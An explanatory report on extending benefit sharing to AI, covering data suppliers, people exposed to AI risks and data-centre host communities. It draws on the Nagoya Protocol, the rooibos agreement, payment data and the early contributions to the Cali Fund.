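# Benefit sharing for communities whose data and exposure train AI systems

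## What is benefit sharing, and who in AI could claim it?

Benefit sharing means giving people who supply a resource, or who bear a project's burdens, part of the gains. The gains may be money, such as a royalty, or something in kind, such as a clinic or cheap electricity. Governments wrote the idea into international law in 1992 for plants, animals and microbes, and dam builders and city property developers use versions of it with the people who live beside their projects. Researchers and advocacy groups now propose it for artificial intelligence. AI companies build their systems from material that millions of other people made, and some run those systems among people who never agreed to take part. Their data centres also draw on local water and power.

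Benefit sharing has no single settled definition. *A scoping review of considerations and practices for benefit sharing in biobanking* covered 29 articles on biobanks, which are stores of human tissue and data kept for research. Only three of the articles defined "benefit", and twelve gave some account of benefit sharing. Seven of those twelve borrowed wording from the ethicist Doris Schroeder and colleagues, in which providers of human genetic resources receive a portion of the profits or other advantages from their use, for the sake of justice in exchange. That wording contains a moral claim, explained in the legal analysis *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?*, that whoever makes the research possible has a right to some of what it yields.

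*Benefit Sharing*, a handbook chapter by Schroeder (2019), separates two ideas that are often conflated. Under fairness in exchange, only those who took part have a claim. Under distributive fairness, the gains of science go to people who need them, whether or not they contributed. The choice between these ideas affects who can claim benefits from AI. A Māori speaker who recorded sentences for a speech recogniser has a claim in exchange, while a farmer who has never been online has only a distributive claim.

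In *The need for an international legal concept of fair and equitable benefit-sharing*, the legal scholar Morgera (2016) compares treaties in which sharing also requires working out together what the benefits are and how to divide them. On that reading, a company that decides on its own to give teachers free accounts is making a gift rather than sharing benefits.

### Neighbouring kinds of payment

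A wage pays for work done, so an AI company that pays an annotator (a person who labels examples or grades a model's answers) by the hour owes nothing beyond that wage, however much the model later earns. A licence fee pays the owner of a right for permission to use what it covers. News Corp, the newspaper publisher, licensed its articles to OpenAI for roughly $250 million over five years. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) reports no disclosed term in such news deals that raises the payment if the buyer's revenue grows.

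Benefit sharing differs from damages, which repair a wrong. Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with authors over pirated books closed a dispute about past copying and gave the authors no stake in later earnings. It also differs from the compensation that people displaced by dams receive for lost land and houses. *Hydropower benefit-sharing and resettlement* describes benefit sharing as an additional long-term gain that the affected people help to choose. The IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, acknowledges that compensation and benefit sharing overlap in practice. An AI company that deepens the wells its data centre has drained is replacing a loss, while one that makes a yearly payment to local schools from the centre's revenue is providing an additional gain.

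Tax differs from benefit sharing because it goes into a general budget, and the legislature decides who gains from it. The income tax that an AI company pays in the United States does nothing in particular for the Kenyan or Vietnamese speakers whose text it used. The editorial *Genetic Benefit Sharing* argues, in the case of drug companies, that tax is a civic duty that falls on everyone, so paying it cannot settle a special debt to contributors. A universal dividend funded by a tax on AI profits would pay every resident the same sum, so a speaker who recorded sentences would get no more than a neighbour who did nothing. A levy on AI revenue counts as benefit sharing only if the rule reserves the proceeds for the groups that contributed.

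### Two existing models

Before 1992, collectors took plants and microbes from other countries more or less first come, first served, because nature was considered the common heritage of humankind. The Convention on Biological Diversity replaced that principle with national sovereignty over genetic resources, and the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 added detailed rules. A company that wants a genetic resource must first obtain prior informed consent, meaning permission from a provider who knows the intended use. It then signs mutually agreed terms, a contract that sets what it will share. Lawyers call this scheme access and benefit sharing. It does not cover human genetic material. If the scheme were applied to AI, the resource would be a body of data and the user would be the developer.

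In a community benefits agreement, a developer who wants to build, for example, a stadium or an office block promises local residents benefits such as jobs or affordable flats, and residents' groups in return support the project or drop their opposition. The residents usually have no property right to bargain with. They have leverage because they can withhold support the developer needs, and local opposition can delay or block a planning application. An AI company might sign such an agreement over a data centre, or perhaps over a fleet of driverless cars.

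### Suppliers, exposed people and hosts

People contribute to AI systems in two ways. The more familiar is supplying data, and suppliers differ in what they knew and agreed to. Māori speakers in New Zealand produced, annotated and cleaned enough language data to build spell-checkers and speech recognition, then kept companies from accessing it. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that the community insists any tool built on the data must benefit Māori people first. Patients are in a weaker position. Hospitals and universities recorded their brain activity for diagnosis or research, and developers now pool those recordings to train general-purpose models that can end up in commercial products.

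Most web authors did not know they were supplying training data. By early 2024 the discussion site Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million and passed nothing on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals and found six that mention a revenue share for contributors. Only one of the six has a public figure, which is $2,500. Their sample leans towards large, English-language and American deals, so private contracts may be more generous to contributors, though no public evidence suggests they are. Paid annotators, the remaining group of suppliers, produce data to order.

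The less familiar way to contribute is through exposure, which means being subject to the risks of a system in use, whether by choice or not. When a cyclist swerves around a driverless car at a junction, the car's sensors record the near miss, and engineers use the recording to correct the next version of the software. The cyclist has in a sense supplied data, but has also taken on a physical risk, and could have avoided it only by staying off the road. Similarly, a lender's model scores loan applicants, and whether each borrower repays becomes a training example. Applicants whom the model wrongly rejects never generate that example, but the error still harms them.

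Research ethics has a principle that bears on benefit sharing. The Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on experiments with human subjects, addresses who should receive the benefits of research and bear its burdens. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) applies this question to teams that collect images of racial minorities to reduce bias in image recognition, after which the improved systems can be used for predictive policing against the same minorities. A company running a commercial taxi service does not call it research, so the principle applies to road users only by analogy.

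Host communities, the people who live where a company builds a data centre, are a third case. As hosts, they supply no training data and the model learns nothing from their exposure, but they bear the burdens of the centre's construction and operation. In a submission to a United Nations expert body, IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice (2025) wrote that companies increasingly put data centres where water and energy are already scarce, and that the centres take both from farming. Hosts therefore resemble the neighbours of a dam, for whom the IFC lists revenue shares, community funds and preferential electricity rates. They have the weakest connection to the technology of any claimant but possibly the most leverage, because a company can train on a forum post without asking but cannot easily build a data centre without a permit.

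### Grounds for a claim

The most common argument for benefit sharing is that people who contribute something should get a return. The ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, called this compensatory justice in its *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000). In AI, the strongest support for this argument comes from Kandpal and Raffel (2025), who estimated in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* what it would cost to pay people to write a large language model's training text. Even at modest rates, the bill would exceed the other costs of building the model. The astronomer Williams (2026) concludes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that the training material accounts for most of a model's value, and notes that rival companies all draw on the same public text.

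The estimated cost of rewriting the training text does not determine the size of anyone's share, because what a text would cost to rewrite is not the same as what it adds to a product. And if every company starts from the same public text, that text cannot explain why one company's model earns more than another's. The estimate does show that the free input is large, and that developers have avoided a cost that would otherwise dominate their budgets.

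Exposure to risk is a separate ground for payment, and it doesn't require any contribution. It covers the cyclist and the data centre's neighbours. Unlike damages, this payment can be claimed even if no accident happens. One difficulty is that ordinary drivers also impose risks on cyclists and pay them nothing. But those drivers bear the risks that other drivers create, while the owners of a company's fleet are mostly elsewhere and so not exposed to the risk it adds to the street.

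The remaining ground is unequal bargaining power. Schroeder cites the philosopher Robert Mayer's account of exploitation, in which one party gains wrongfully by failing to benefit another as fairness requires. Reddit's users accepted standard terms with a click and had nobody to bargain with. Google, Perplexity, and OpenAI with its partner Microsoft are the buyers in more than 40 per cent of the deals that Jia and colleagues found. The HUGO committee thought that a vast difference in power, combined with the prospect of substantial profit, was itself a reason to share some of that profit.

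A payment may leave the inequality between the parties unchanged. Morgera warns that contracts between unequal parties raise this problem, and cites field evidence that benefit sharing sometimes leaves vulnerable people with less control over their resources. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) conclude that people affected by AI should have a say in its aims and limits. They also want returns for the communities that produced the data, but they give priority to power over the system. Someone who accepts the bargaining argument will probably favor an approach closer to theirs than to a royalty scheme.

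### Three objections

Each person's contribution is tiny. If Reddit had divided its $203 million among, say, 100 million account holders, each would have received about two dollars, and removing any one of them would have made the model no worse. The usual reply is that the claim belongs to the group, so payment should go to a collective body or fund. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) grants that no single person's brain patterns could support an AI system, but points out that tens of thousands of recordings together can support a very valuable one. A harder objection is that whole groups may be replaceable too. Jia and colleagues admit that where data is abundant and interchangeable, buyers can push the price towards zero, and that pooling contributors may not prevent this. Speakers of a small language, whose data is scarce, are in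 a much stronger position than writers of ordinary English web pages.

Much of the data was free to read, but Williams argues that openness came with expectations and sometimes with conditions. The GNU General Public License, for instance, lets anyone modify a program provided that derived works stay under the same licence. Authors who publish for readers have not thereby agreed to industrial copying, and there is no practical way to ask millions of them. Williams compares the result to enclosure, in which English landowners turned common fields into private property between about 1600 and 1800. The comparison is imperfect because a field feeds a limited number of cows, while a text can serve any number of readers, even after a company trains on it. The historical part of the argument is stronger. Governments also once treated plants and microbes as free to take, but they changed the rule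 in 1992 because the countries that supplied the material had to pay for the products made from it. The objection that the data was free to read also doesn't apply to patients or Māori speakers, who never published their data to the world.

One objection to benefit sharing is that users already gain from the product, often without paying. Jia and colleagues answer that users exchange their data only for the free service, and that training a model for other markets is a further use they did not consider when they signed up. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?*, support this with a hypothetical case. Thuy, a Vietnamese cultural activist, labels photographs of artefacts so that an image generator will depict her culture accurately. The company pays her once and puts the improved model behind a paywall, so her community must pay to use what she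 helped to make. The objection still has force for a contributor who uses a good model free of charge every day, since the service may well be worth more than any payment a fund could make. It has no force for people who cannot access the product, or whom the product only monitors and scores.

### From tissue samples to training data

Doctors and patients argued over much of this before AI companies existed. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California held, in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, that a patient had no property right in cells his doctors had removed and turned into a lucrative product. The biodiversity treaty, two years later, did not cover human material. The HUGO committee addressed that gap in 2000, after private spending on genetic research had overtaken government spending. It proposed that companies give perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of annual net profit to health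 care or humanitarian work. It also wanted every member of a contributing group to benefit, including those who gave no sample, because it thought paying only the participants could divide the group.

In 2008 the World Medical Association added a statement to the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for clinical research, that trial patients were entitled to share any resulting benefits. By 2013 it had removed that statement and kept a narrower duty to plan for patients who still need the treatment after a trial. Schroeder found few reported successes of benefit sharing in between.

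AI ethics adopted the idea anyway. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) lists the Nagoya Protocol among its precedents for giving affected people a say, and IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice ask companies to share the revenue from AI models with the communities whose data trained them. Hanley and colleagues' work on brain data is the closest link to the older debate. They reject *Moore* as a moral guide and hold that contributors must have some claim, but they oppose paying individuals, because a market in brain recordings would treat bodies as a source of income and put the most pressure on poor people to sell data they would rather keep private. They prefer returns to the institutions and communities behind the data, such as subsidised prices or shared infrastructure, on terms an auditor could check. The argument from dignity suits health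 records but carries less weight for journalists and novelists, who sell their words for a living.

### Do paid annotators have a claim beyond the wage?

Annotators are the data suppliers whose claim to benefit sharing is hardest to judge, because they have already been paid, though often very little. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) reports that pay for data work in poorer countries frequently falls below the local minimum wage. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) connects the low pay to the invisibility of the work, which helps companies present AI as fully automatic. But the remedy for underpayment is a higher wage, and most employees hold no share in what their employer sells.

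The HUGO committee allowed researchers to reimburse people for their time and inconvenience even where the wider community also received a share, which treats the two as separate debts. On this view, Thuy's fee pays for her hours but not for her knowledge of Vietnamese artefacts, which she holds in common with many people who received no fee. An annotator who sorts photographs of traffic lights brings no such shared knowledge. Annotators who spend their days grading violent or abusive material have a separate additional claim because of the risk to their health.

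There is no settled form for an extra return. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, because few companies could afford to pay all data creators in advance and a contributor to a very profitable model could earn far more than any fixed fee. *Building Better* (2024) recommends that researchers offer annotators co-authorship alongside fair, contractually guaranteed pay, though co-authorship is worth much more to a graduate student than to someone labelling images to cover the rent. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* describes how Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, tried to go beyond a living wage when it built a safety test for AI models, and found little guidance on how to do so. Tattle paid its contributors, who included journalists, social workers and psychologists, 1,200 rupees an hour. Some of them regarded the money as secondary. Fewer people took part than Tattle had planned for, and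 part of the budget was left over.

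## How does benefit sharing for genetic resources work, and what has it paid?

Governments have written rules on who must ask permission to use plants, animals and microbes, whom they must ask and what the contract should cover. Nothing comparable exists for data work. The rules for genetic resources come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose three aims are conservation, sustainable use and the fair sharing of benefits, and from the Nagoya Protocol that supplements it. Nearly every country has ratified the Convention, with the United States the main exception.

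Under the Convention, a country could insist on a contract before a foreign collector left with a plant, but it had little control over the plant once it reached a laboratory abroad. States wrote the Protocol partly to fix this, and it took effect in 2014. It requires countries that demand consent to publish clear procedures for obtaining it, and countries where the research takes place to check that researchers and companies followed the providing country's rules. The Protocol had 142 member states in March 2026.

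### From consent to checkpoint

Under the Protocol, a company owes a share for "utilisation" of a resource, which means research and development on its genetic or biochemical make-up, and not for merely possessing it. A shop that sells mangoes owes nothing, while a company that studies the fruit's compounds for a skin cream may owe a share. The boundary is often less clear. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), a review by the Convention's permanent staff, the European Union and its members still find the definition hard to apply.

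Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a root that grows in Cameroon. It first applies to Cameroon's national authority for prior informed consent. Consent lasts a year and lets the company negotiate with the root's provider, such as a village. If the two sides reach mutually agreed terms, the company can apply for a permit, which Cameroon issues to anyone with valid consent and a contract. In Peru, by contrast, the national authority signs the contract itself, and in Malta the contract serves as the permit.

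If villagers also told the company what the root is good for, the company needs the approval of the people who hold that knowledge. Of the 69 countries that report having Indigenous peoples or local communities, 56 have at least some rules on this approval. Many have not yet put them into practice, and some have never received a request.

The contract can include almost any benefit the parties agree on, such as fees, royalties, training or a copy of the research results. One Ethiopian agreement combined $50,000 up front, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5 per cent of net profits. Palau's law requires every contract to contain fourteen elements, including limits on the field of use. These limits are important because a university may collect a plant for botany and later license one of its compounds to a drug company. Several governments told the Secretariat that they were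 unsure how to handle such a change of purpose.

Once Cameroon has issued the permit, it publishes the details in the ABS Clearing-House, an online register that the Secretariat runs. The published record, called an internationally recognised certificate of compliance, lets an official in another country confirm that the company had consent and a contract, without having to interpret Cameroonian law.

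The official who needs this confirmation works at a checkpoint, an authority in the user's country that collects information about the use of genetic resources. In the European Union, users declare twice that they have followed the provider's rules, once during research and again at the final stage of product development. The authority can then send Cameroon a message called a checkpoint communiqué through the register, so that Cameroon learns a product is coming and can ask about its share. Other countries place their checkpoints at the border, in the patent office or in a research ministry. South Korea has six checkpoints, which can investigate a suspected breach and recommend a remedy. Even when every authority does its part, years or decades can pass between the first permit and a payment.

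### What lies outside the rules

The Convention's members confirmed in 1995 that it excludes human genetic material, and some national laws repeat the exclusion. A government can consent to the use of plants because the treaty recognises its authority over them. Few people would accept a government's consent to the use of their medical records or their voice, so a scheme for AI training data that copied the Protocol would need a different rule for who can give consent.

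Some countries also exempt material that collectors acquired before the Convention came into force. Costa Rica requires no consent for collections established before April 2007 if nobody is certain where the contents came from. A similar cut-off in a rule on training data would exempt whatever companies had already copied from the web, and the large developers have copied a great deal.

Other common exemptions cover plants traded in bulk as commodities, non-commercial research, and crops under a separate treaty on food and agriculture. France also exempts species that laboratories routinely use as models. A country may also choose not to require consent at all. Of the 95 countries that answered the question, 21 have made that choice, and more than half of these belong to the United Nations group of Western European and similar states.

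### The rooibos agreement

South Africa's agreement over rooibos tea is the largest that any industry has made with Indigenous peoples. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (2019) gives a sympathetic account of its history, since its authors include the lawyer who acted for the San and a co-chair of the Nagoya negotiations. Rooibos grows in the Cederberg mountains north of Cape Town. Two Indigenous peoples, the San and the Khoi, knew the plant long before European settlers began to trade it, and in 2010 the South African San Council demanded a share of the industry's income.

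The tea companies objected that San and Khoi ancestors had passed on their knowledge in the eighteenth century, long before the 1992 Convention, and that people had been selling the tea freely for about 150 years. They also argued that they sold only dried leaves and did no research on the plant's genetic make-up. The Convention alone might not have overcome either objection, but South Africa's Biodiversity Act of 2004 also covers unmodified plants that companies sell on the strength of traditional knowledge. The San and Khoi could also point to advertisements that used images of their peoples to sell tea, and to more than 140 pending patents on the plant's properties.

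The companies objected that the knowledge had long been public, which closely resembles the argument that AI developers may train on anything that is free to read. South Africa answered the companies with a broader statute, which the treaty permitted but did not require.

Rooibos companies also negotiated because they feared that the government would refuse them a licence to operate without an agreement, according to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*. The talks still took nine years. The Khoi had an equally good claim to the knowledge, so in 2012 the San and Khoi agreed to negotiate together and divide any proceeds equally. Small-scale farmers in the Cederberg later obtained seats in the Khoi delegation. The San Council had one or two paid staff, and its lawyer did most of the work without a fee, while the industry had accountants and an international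 law firm.

The parties signed in March 2019, though the government dates the agreement from that November. Processors pay a levy of 1.5 per cent of the farm gate price, which is what they pay farmers for unprocessed rooibos. A processor that buys leaf for R1 million pays the government R15,000 at the end of the year, and the government passes R7,500 each to a San trust and a Khoi trust. Only ten processors pay, so the levy is fairly simple to collect. It covers the leaf whether it ends up in tea, cosmetics or food flavourings.

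South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment reports in *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities* that the first payment, in 2022, was just over R12.2 million, with R6,138,961.25 for each trust. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, the processors must have bought about R819 million of leaf that year. Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives (2025), in *SA’s small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough*, estimate that the levy raises about $700,000 a year from an industry that sells more than 22,000 tons of tea. The San and Khoi trusts together therefore receive roughly three US cents per kilogram.

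Wynberg and her colleagues, who have worked with small-scale rooibos farmers for decades, are critical of the result. These farmers receive 5 per cent of the benefits, or around $35,000 a year between them, and must contribute to the levy as producers. Some do not recognise the councils that negotiated for them. The agreement does nothing about land, so the white-dominated industry still grows about 93 per cent of the tea. The criticism about land sets a high standard, since the 1.5 per cent levy was not designed to redistribute farms, but it does show that a royalty changes little when its recipients own almost none of the industry.

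The department called the first year a pilot, and began reviewing the terms and working on non-monetary benefits such as bursaries and jobs. The buchu and honeybush industries, which sell two other South African plants, have since begun to adopt the same model. In a newspaper article, *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea* (October 2026), Trapido finds that all three agreements recognise traditional knowledge but need greater transparency.

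### What has the Protocol paid?

In 2026 governments published their first full national reports on the Protocol, which made it possible to add up the money. The CBD Secretariat did so, and so did Van Vooren and Gevrenova, two lawyers at Covington & Burling, which advises pharmaceutical, food and cosmetics companies on these laws.

| | CBD Secretariat | Van Vooren and Gevrenova |
|---|---|---|
| National reports on the Protocol | 96, plus reports on the Convention | 103 |
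| Countries that reported receiving money | 28 of the 74 that require consent | 22 of the 65 with ABS laws |
| Total | about $53 million | about $54 million |
| India | $34.6 million | $35.1 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |

The totals agree closely, but both use the same governments' statements, so the agreement confirms only the arithmetic. The Secretariat chose a midpoint between its lowest and highest readings of the data because countries had used different currencies, periods and definitions. Van Vooren and Gevrenova add Indonesia (about $2.4 million) and Brazil (about $2.0 million), and calculate that these two and the three countries in the table received about 92 per cent of all the money.

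Over an average reporting period of about 8.5 years, $54 million comes to roughly $6.4 million a year worldwide. That is about $290,000 a year for each of the 22 countries that received anything, or just under $100,000 for each of the 65 with laws. The lawyers' published averages are slightly lower, at $6.2 million, $280,000 and $96,000. India raises the average for the countries that were paid, and the other 21 received about $106,000 a year each.

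The true total could be higher. Many governments have no system for tracking payments, South Korea withholds its figures to protect trade secrets, and South Africa leaves out what companies pay directly to harvesters. Brazil's $2.0 million could make the total slightly too high, because it covers about 25 years and some of it may predate the Protocol.

Payments for traditional knowledge are a small part of the total, about $4 million by the lawyers' count. Ten countries told the Secretariat they had received such payments. Bhutan, one of the few to describe its payments in detail, received $35,539 for traditional knowledge and paid $29,096 of it directly to the community groups concerned.

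The kind of payment also helps explain the low total. Access fees and upfront payments are the most common form, reported by 22 countries. Only 12 reported milestone payments, royalties or licence fees, which can grow if a product succeeds. Most permits are for non-commercial research, which produces no sales to share. Costa Rica found that its agreements with drug companies in the 1990s brought in little, because few compounds reach the market and those that do take many years. It has had better results with cosmetics and food supplements, which companies can start selling sooner.

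Benefits in kind are more widespread. Of the 74 countries that require consent, 59 reported receiving some, most often research results, joint publications or training. Malawian scientists learned genomic analysis in partner laboratories abroad. In Ethiopia, a project to sell products from East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that pumps water to one village around the clock. These benefits are hard to compare with a royalty. Many go to universities and gene banks, so a village that supplied a plant may receive none.

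### Who checks, and who gets punished?

Checkpoints are the weakest part of the system. By March 2026, 65 of the Protocol's 142 members had designated at least one. Checkpoints in 33 countries had received information from a user, and 15 countries had published a total of 371 communiqués. Almost every Western European state has a checkpoint, while about three-quarters of Asia-Pacific members and two-thirds of African members have none. Certificates have progressed further, from 146 in 2018 to 6,269 in 2026, though governments have issued roughly 24,000 permits. Some of those permits do not qualify for a certificate because the holder never agreed terms with a provider.

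Penalties are rare. Of the 78 countries with rules to make their own users comply, 19 have dealt with a breach. Germany has imposed two fines, and in its other cases the users obtained the missing documents afterwards. The United Kingdom built an automated tool that screened 62,973 research projects to see whether its rules might apply, and has sent 12 letters of advice to organisations that did not comply. The Dominican Republic and Ethiopia have cancelled contracts, and Kiribati bars offending researchers from working there again.

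Few penalties could mean that nearly everyone complies or that nobody checks, but Germany's experience suggests that enforcement can also fail when provider countries don't respond. When German officials suspected a breach, they sometimes asked the provider country whether its law applied. Some countries never replied, so Germany had to drop those cases without knowing whether anyone had broken the law.

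The best-known court judgment on benefit sharing involved Divya Pharmacy, an Indian maker of Ayurvedic medicines. The biodiversity board of the state of Uttarakhand demanded a share of the company's revenue. Divya refused to pay, arguing that India's Biological Diversity Act placed this duty only on foreign companies. In December 2018 the High Court of Uttarakhand rejected the argument and upheld the board's power to charge Indian companies too. The ruling mattered well beyond Divya because most businesses that use Indian medicinal plants in bulk are Indian.

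In both the Divya case and the rooibos agreement, the authority could act against the payer directly, without relying on a checkpoint abroad. The Indian board could take the company to a local court, and South Africa's government could withhold a licence from a tea processor. This is a weakness of the Protocol as a template for AI, because the developer that trains on Vietnamese or Kenyan text is usually in another country. A claim against it would depend on the cross-border checks, which have led to two reported fines in Germany and a dozen letters in Britain.

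### Do transaction costs or governments explain the low payments?

Van Vooren and Gevrenova, both lawyers, blame the design of the system. In their experience, a large life-sciences company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year to comply with more than a hundred national laws, and a few spend over $10 million. A single company at the top of that range spends more on lawyers, tracking systems and staff than all the provider countries together receive. They conclude that companies are trying to comply, and that transaction costs absorb most of the money that might have gone to conservation.

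The spending estimates come from a firm that sells compliance advice and does not name the companies. Van Vooren also represents industry on the steering committee of the Cali Fund, the newer UN fund for companies that use genetic data. But other evidence supports the general complaint. Governments themselves told the Secretariat that users struggle with outdated information, slow replies and rules that differ from country to country. Governments' own costs can also be high. Administering Brazil's benefit-sharing fund cost at least $315,000 between 2020 and May 2025, about 16 per cent of everything the country reported over 25 years.

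The evidence that high compliance costs lead to low payments is weaker. A company that saved $2 million on lawyers would not send the money to a village in Cameroon unless a rule or contract required it to. Compliance costs reduce payments only if they discourage companies from making agreements. This probably happens, but the national reports offer little direct evidence of it. The closest example is Peru, where users complained that the required payment of 15 per cent of net sales for traditional knowledge was too high, and the government thinks this may have held up negotiations. But that complaint was about the payment itself, so cheaper paperwork would not resolve it.

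In a statement for the August 2026 talks in Nairobi, where governments reviewed the Protocol, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) expressed concern at only "moderate progress" on the Protocol's provisions on traditional knowledge and called on governments to carry them out. It also asked them to write the full participation of Indigenous peoples into the planned guidance on access procedures. The draft conclusions attached to the statement describe the limited progress on checkpoints as concerning and warn that counting laws and offices does not show whether they work.

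The Forum's statement gives no figures, but the Secretariat's data support much of it. A country cannot collect a share if it has no working authority to grant consent. Of the 110 countries with at least one ABS measure, 44 say they need more measures before they can fully apply the Protocol. Countries that received nothing often said they had issued no permits, or only permits for non-commercial research.

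Another cause, which neither side says much about, is that few plants become profitable products. Several countries had granted commercial access and were still waiting for a product to go on sale. The San had already had the same experience with hoodia, a succulent that suppresses appetite. Two multinationals licensed it in turn, and both returned the licence without selling anything.

The two explanations overlap more than their supporters suggest. When a ministry takes a year to answer an email, it creates a transaction cost for the company and also fails to do its job for the village. Clear procedures and staffed offices would help both, so the Forum's demand is a good first remedy even for someone who accepts the lawyers' explanation.

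Better administration would still not produce large sums. India collected about $4.2 million a year, far more than any other country. If all 65 countries with laws matched it, which is very unlikely because few of them have India's plants and industries, the total would be around $270 million a year. Governments estimated in 2022 that the world needs another $200 billion a year to protect biodiversity, so that total would cover less than a fifth of one per cent of the need. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Protocol because, as Van Vooren and Gevrenova accept, its contracts were meant to secure fairness between one provider and one user. A village with a new water supply may judge its contract a success. The contracts work best when a company needs a particular plant from a particular place. An AI model draws on millions of sources and has no such one-to-one relationship with most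 of them.

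## What happened when benefit sharing was extended to genetic data?

Scientists sequence an organism by reading its DNA as a string of letters, then post the result in a public database for anyone to download. Treaty negotiators call this digital sequence information, or DSI. Researchers and companies can use it to study and modify genetic material without access to the organism, according to a commentary from the London School of Economics (LSE). The Nagoya Protocol's permits and contracts apply from the moment someone collects a physical sample, so in most countries they don't cover downloads.

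Governments agreed in 2022 to share the benefits of genetic data and settled the details in 2024. They left the databases open and asked companies that profit from the data to pay into a common fund, which had received $7,085 by October 2026. This arrangement is the closest any treaty has come to addressing the problem that AI training data poses.

### Why consent fails for sequences

A French cosmetics company that wants a Cameroonian root has to deal with Cameroon, because the root grows there. But suppose a university team collected the root ten years ago under a valid permit for botanical research, sequenced it and posted the sequence in GenBank, the American public database. Journals usually require this before they publish a paper. The company can now download the sequence in Paris without registering and without any Cameroonian official knowing. Cameroon could not easily withdraw the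 file, since GenBank and its European and Japanese counterparts copy one another's contents every day.

Even an honest company would struggle to work out whom to pay. A chemist who wants a better enzyme compares one sequence with many others, most of which help only by showing which parts of the enzyme vary between species and which stay the same. If a thousand species from sixty countries informed the design, no single country could claim the product, and negotiating sixty contracts would be impractical. The finished enzyme may match none of the sequences. Many database entries also lack a reliable record of where the organism came from.

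Training data raises the same difficulties, since a developer mixes each web page with billions of others. In both cases, a rule requiring permission from each provider would either stop the activity or, more likely, go unenforced.

Genetic data differs from AI training data in two ways. When the talks began, poorer countries already had a recognised claim based on sovereignty over genetic resources, although governments disagreed about whether it extended to data. No treaty gives Vietnam a comparable claim over text in Vietnamese. Most web text has an author who holds the copyright, whereas a natural DNA sequence usually has no private owner, and the scientists who post sequences want other people to reuse them. People who wrote training data therefore have a weaker position in international law than the countries the sequences came from, but a stronger one in national courts.

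### Open access plus a shared fund

At their 2022 conference in Montreal, the Convention's members accepted that nobody could practically track every sequence. Their decision 15/9 set up a multilateral mechanism, one arrangement for all users and countries in place of separate contracts. It had to raise money without hindering research or closing the databases. Two years later in Cali, Colombia, decision 16/2, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), set the working rules and named the shared fund the Cali Fund.

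The fund covers publicly available sequences that no contract already governs. If the cosmetics company had signed terms with Cameroon that restricted the root's sequence, those terms would still apply. For everything else, a company that uses DSI should contribute according to its size. A company counts as large if, averaged over three years, it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Large companies should pay an indicative rate of 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The two formulas give the same sum at a profit margin of 10 per cent. A company with a higher margin pays less under the revenue formula, and the decision does not specify who chooses between them.

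The rate applies to a company's total profits, not only those from products that began with a sequence, so nobody has to trace profits back to sequences. A drug company with one sequence-based medicine owes as much as an equally profitable rival with twenty. The rule is crude, but the amount owed is easy to calculate from published accounts.

An annex lists the sectors that may benefit from DSI: pharmaceuticals, food and health supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, "including artificial intelligence". AI services are covered only where they relate to genetic data, so a company that sells a chatbot and does no biology falls outside the list. A large technology company with a small biology unit is a harder case, because the rate, read literally, would also apply to its profits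 from advertising or cloud computing.

A company in a listed sector is expected to pay only if it uses digital sequence information "directly or indirectly", and governments have not agreed on what indirect use means. Under the decision, public databases and public research and academic institutions are not expected to contribute money.

Payment is voluntary. Dwyer (2025) reports in *Revealed*, for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding rule. Earlier negotiating papers used words such as "shall", but the final text uses "should". It invites governments to encourage companies to contribute, by law if they wish, but does not require governments to do so.

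A company that contributes receives a certificate. For that year, the certificate counts as proof that the company has shared the money it owed for all the digital sequence information (DSI) the mechanism covers, and the company should not be expected to contribute more under the mechanism.

The money goes to a trust fund that the United Nations administers. At least half should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, and should reach them through their governments or through direct payments to institutions they choose. The decision qualifies this with "where appropriate" and makes it subject to national law. The rest is for conservation, research and training in developing countries and countries with economies in transition. The criteria governments listed for dividing it are how rich a country is in species, where the sequences came from and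 how much help the country needs.

Under these rules, a village whose plant appears in a thousand database entries has no stronger claim than a village whose plants nobody has sequenced. By Schroeder's distinction, charging companies because they gained from the data is fairness in exchange, but sending the money mostly to places with biodiversity and need is closer to distributive fairness. Nobody had a workable way to identify the contributors, so it is hard to see how the negotiators could have based the payouts on exchange too.

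### The first twenty months

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Astrid Schomaker, the Convention's executive secretary, expected donations "very soon", though not in large numbers. In August the fund was still empty. In September she said that companies hesitated to go first because of unresolved issues, according to Carbon Pulse's *First pledges to Cali Fund expected before COP17, UN biodiversity boss says* (2025). The first payment, of $1,000, came on 19 November 2025, and the British government called it a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

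As of 20 October 2026, three companies had paid into the UN biodiversity fund, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. TierraViva AI, a British firm, gave the first $1,000, Prozomix, also British, gave $5,000, and E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571 in total.

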